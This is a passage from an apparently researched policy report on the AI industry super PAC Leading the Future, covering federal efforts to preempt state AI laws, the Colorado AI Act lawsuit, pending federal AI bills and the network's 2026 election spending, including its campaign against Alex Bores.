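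The network's relations with the White House had also been poor only weeks before. In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that no group run by "Schumer acolytes" would have the president's blessing, an apparent reference to Josh Vlasto's former job with Senator Chuck Schumer. The official added that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The network had launched without consulting the White House, and officials feared that its bipartisan spending would help Democrats retake the House.

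The dispute was over elections, not AI policy, and it did not keep Leamer out of the White House in November. Still, the dispute makes it unlikely that the network was steering Trump's AI policy that autumn. The network was more probably supporting a policy the White House already wanted. It needed to change minds in Congress, but its campaign there did not get preemption into the defence bill.

### What the agencies have done since

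The Commerce Department, NTIA and the FTC all missed their 11 March 2026 deadline. Commerce had still not published its list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that spring. Until the list appeared, the FCC's 90-day period could not begin and states could not know whether their broadband money was at risk.

In early March, NTIA postponed its guidance on the $21 billion, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend part of the money on connecting homes and businesses that the previous year's bidding had missed. It would not address other uses until it knew more about what this extra round would cost.

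The steps NTIA set out for the extra round could take 277 days and run into the middle of 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) quotes one outside estimate that the round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave $12 billion to $15 billion to put pressure on states. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that six senators wrote to the administration in September to demand the missing guidance. One of the letter's two leaders was Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium.

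On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI Act before it took effect on 30 June. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

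It is unclear whether the task force was behind the intervention. Jenner & Block thought the order could well have prompted it, but noted that the announcement did not mention the task force and that the complaint did not discuss effects on interstate commerce. Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that the department did not immediately answer a question about the connection. In June the Associated Press wrote that the White House had given no indication that it was enforcing the order by challenging a state AI law in court or withholding money. The AP was right about the money but overlooked the Colorado case, unless that case is considered separate from the order.

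Colorado had repealed the act by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The lawsuit may have added pressure. But Proskauer's account, written while the act was still due to take effect, also describes efforts to amend and delay it, so the federal government was not solely responsible for the repeal.

The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July. The FTC (2026) again used Colorado's act as its example, describing such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means a state law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never expressly overrode it. A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads a statute, which courts may read differently. In comments opposing the proposal, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that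 the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

State legislators do not appear to have been deterred. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Some states retreated from broad laws on bias in AI systems, but the Associated Press attributed this to resistance from their governors, not to Trump's order.

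### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, the proposal to Congress that the order had called for. The White House urged Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, and to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's approach to AI. The president now formally backed what Leamer had gone to the White House to discuss, but Congress still had to write and pass a law.

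The most serious attempt came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, with two more supporters from each party. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that states would keep their power to protect children.

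Andreessen Horowitz had asked Congress for a similar division of authority, with the federal government regulating how companies develop models. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft combined preemption with federal requirements, and these went further than the firm's roadmap. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish "frontier AI frameworks", as they already must in California, whereas the firm had proposed only basic disclosures about each model. The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI systems.

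Safety groups thought those duties were too little to make up for what the states would lose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said in a Roll Call article republished by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much.

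Industry and labour groups also opposed the bill, and the Associated Press described "withering criticism from key Democrats and Republicans". The three-year limit evidently wasn't enough of a compromise. Obernolte and Trahan then produced a new version, the FRONTIER Act. One advocacy group, quoted by Capitol Releases, called it "a serious step forward". By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

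### Federal bills in December 2026

By 4 December 2026, the leading federal bills no longer offered the preemption the network wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), identified three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would preempt stronger state laws.

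- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

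All three would set a federal floor that states could exceed, so they would leave in place the "fragmented, state-by-state approach" that Leading the Future campaigns against. Hashim and colleagues called the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The shift is real but partly reflects who wrote the bills. Four of the five named sponsors are Democrats, and the only Republican is Celeste Maloy of Utah, a co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Obernolte, who led the earlier version of FRONTIER with Trahan, has not formally signed on to the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bills are therefore weak evidence of whether Republicans have given up on preemption, and Steve Scalise had insisted on it as recently as July.

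In December 2025, Trump ordered his agencies to fight state AI laws in the name of a "minimally burdensome" standard. The White House has since changed its approach. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, by Bullock's account, officials had dismissed warnings about national security and dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws. By December 2026, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

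## Election spending in 2026 and what it did for preemption

Congress refused preemption twice in 2025, and Leading the Future spent 2026 trying to elect members who would be more favorable to it. Its super PACs spent $37.3 million on 50 House and Senate candidates, according to Citation Needed. More than a fifth of that paid for attacks on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat.

### A strategy borrowed from Fairshake

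The network took its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, was also a Fairshake spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes such groups as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies or potential allies in both parties.

In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. CNBC presents that law as a result of the spending.

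Not all of the network's ads mention the AI industry. American Mission, its Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the Texas House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad made no explicit reference to AI and came closest with a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but the ad did not discuss state AI laws.

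Leading the Future attacked opponents partly to let other politicians know that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, according to Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. As a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, he was a natural target for a group that objected to the original bill. The district was a stranger choice, because it is one of the most Democratic in the country and Bores's main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act. Lasher did not attract similar attacks, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. The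 network was therefore unlikely to gain a friendlier member of Congress by defeating Bores, but his defeat would serve as a warning.

The network did argue for preemption to these voters, complaining in its first ad against Bores of a patchwork of state rules. It also attacked him as a tool of Anthropic, and his opponents repeated the charge. Newsday (2026) reported that Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy heir and rival candidate, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

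The Anthropic-backed Public First joined the race in February with $450,000 for Bores. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future's final total was about $8.2 million.

Estimates of AI-related spending on the race range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they count different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Rogelberg also counts other groups that favour AI safety rules, for totals of $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him. One of these groups, crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, spent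 $3.3 million. NPR's total of more than $29 million includes technology groups more broadly.

Bores's supporters in the industry outspent his attackers by every count, but he still lost the 23 June primary to Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss.

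In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He too had campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. Before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. But Bores also benefited from millions of dollars in friendly advertising, so the backlash cannot explain his whole rise. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he did not claim credit but said the network would keep backing candidates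 who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### Primary wins and a cautious autumn

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two had not yet faced voters. The only one to lose was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, on whom the network spent $1.4 million. Public First's candidates won 10 of 11 races, and only Bores lost. The two networks disagree about preemption, so their similar success rates suggest that both mostly picked candidates who were likely to win.

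Leading the Future and Public First then both spent much less on the general election. When Sledge published his analysis on 29 October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Public First had started spending on the general election only a few days earlier and had spent $1.1 million by 26 October, although Carson had said in July that it planned to spend in 50 to 60 races over the whole campaign. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million by the same date, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. It ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

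Rick Claypool, a critic from Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence in politics, thought the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centres and of AI itself. The network may also have been saving money for the next Congress. It did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

The large exception was South Carolina, where the network backed Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to her Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election, and Citation Needed's tracker now shows $5.2 million, so late filings probably explain much of the difference. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC the network set up late in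 the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. It began running ads in mid-October, just as data centres had become a liability for Graham.

### Reconciling the totals

Reports of "AI super PAC spending" often count Leading the Future and its opponents together. For example, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) gives a mid-August total for groups on both sides. The table separates the main figures by date and coverage.

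| Date in 2026 | Spent | Groups and races covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | More than $24 million | Leading the Future's network, congressional primaries | CNBC |
| Late June | More than $50 million | AI super PACs on both sides | Rogelberg |
| Mid-July | $23.5 million | Leading the Future's network, as counted by OpenSecrets | WYSU |
| Mid-August | $55.5 million | AI super PACs on both sides, federal races | Chenoweth |
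| 3 November | $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, 68 House and Senate seats | White |
| After the election | $37.3 million | Leading the Future's network, 50 federal candidates | Citation Needed |

The last figure is the best measure of the network's own election spending. It consists of $18.5 million from Think Big (the Democratic arm), $16.3 million from American Mission and $2.5 million from Building the Future. About half of the total supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent went to the campaign against Bores.

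Public First's total is less certain. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's general election spending from its total leaves about $27 million for primaries, so Public First must have spent roughly $23 million on them.

Leading the Future's main committee had over $51 million on hand in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The whole network had $34 million in its last report before the election and just over $20 million afterwards. Citation Needed's tracker shows no cash remaining, which does not fit these figures and is probably an error. If the network took in about $76 million, spent $37 million on candidates and has $20 million left, about $18 million went elsewhere. That includes the transfers to the Florida offshoot and Build American AI. The rest may have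 paid for staff, consultants and other costs that do not count as advertising for or against a federal candidate.

### The Delaware companies

The network's filings also show little about who produced its campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny, the network paid more than $30 million through two new Delaware companies for work ranging from ad production to consulting. American Mission used Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants.

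The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about this with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May 2026 and announced it in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). By then, 96.8 percent of Think Big's disbursements had gone to Lantern, and 94.4 percent of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies listed mail centres as their addresses.

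A super PAC may legally hire a contractor that hires others. But the watchdog argues that federal law forbids using a shell company to hide the businesses that do the work, and that these two companies existed only on paper. It suspects that established political firms did the work and did not want the public to know. Some might have feared criticism for helping the AI industry, and others might have feared losing clients because the group supports both parties.

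The network told Wired that its tactics are legal, according to Bot Mutiny. The commission has not settled the matter and, as of late October, lacked the quorum to act on complaints. The allegation is about the network's suppliers, not about whether the super PACs hid their donors or the candidates they supported.

### What the wins and losses show

A group can win nearly every race it enters by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake's spokesman cited a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's 25 primary wins should be checked for the same pattern. Think Big, for instance, spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that Koh led by 15 to 20 points.

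Spending in safe seats can still win goodwill, which would affect how members vote on legislation. Fairshake could reward Democrats who had voted for the crypto industry's two main bills. Leading the Future had no similar voting record to use, because almost every senator had voted against the moratorium and no broad AI framework had come to a vote.

Bores's defeat is also weak evidence of the network's success, since Lasher holds similar views on AI. Its value to the network depends on whether it frightens other lawmakers. At least one, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. The White House had opposed his AI transparency bill, and he criticised AI super PAC money during his state Senate campaign. He won in June.

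Critics point out that crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that White counted, spending $74.7 million on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Brown won election back to the Senate. Leading the Future seems to have spent heavily in only one of the nine, South Carolina. In another race, in North Carolina's 1st district, it spent $509,000 helping the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. She lost in November after Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter AI rules, spent $612,000 against her.

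Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting Rhett Marques, who later lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat.

The results look much more like a national swing against Republicans than a verdict on preemption. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in Kansas and Texas, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. Susan Collins of Maine, who had opposed the 2025 moratorium, was among the Republicans who lost.

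Anger over data centres makes the results even harder to interpret. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the issue helped Democrats in key races. A South Carolinian who voted against "Data Center Darline" may have been thinking of electricity bills, President Trump or the Senate majority. The result does not show whether that voter would prefer federal or state AI rules.

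### What voters and the winners think about preemption

The polls cited during the campaign measured attitudes to AI, data centres and the super PACs:

- In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.
- Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen faster than any other issue in importance, but still ranked 29th of 39.
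- Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, Campaign Legal Center reported.
- Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had support from an AI super PAC.

None of these findings is about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could want a strict national law, strict state laws or both. The Data for Progress result is the most awkward for Leading the Future, but Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and many voters never learn who paid for an ad. The Tech Oversight Project's claim about support for state AI laws would be more relevant if an identified poll supported it.

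The network's support for a winning candidate also doesn't show where that candidate stands on preemption. In May it endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, and it spent $1.1 million on Torres alone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that all three had said AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Someone with that view could support either a federal ceiling or a federal floor. The network will need Democrats to choose the ceiling, since their party will control the next Congress.
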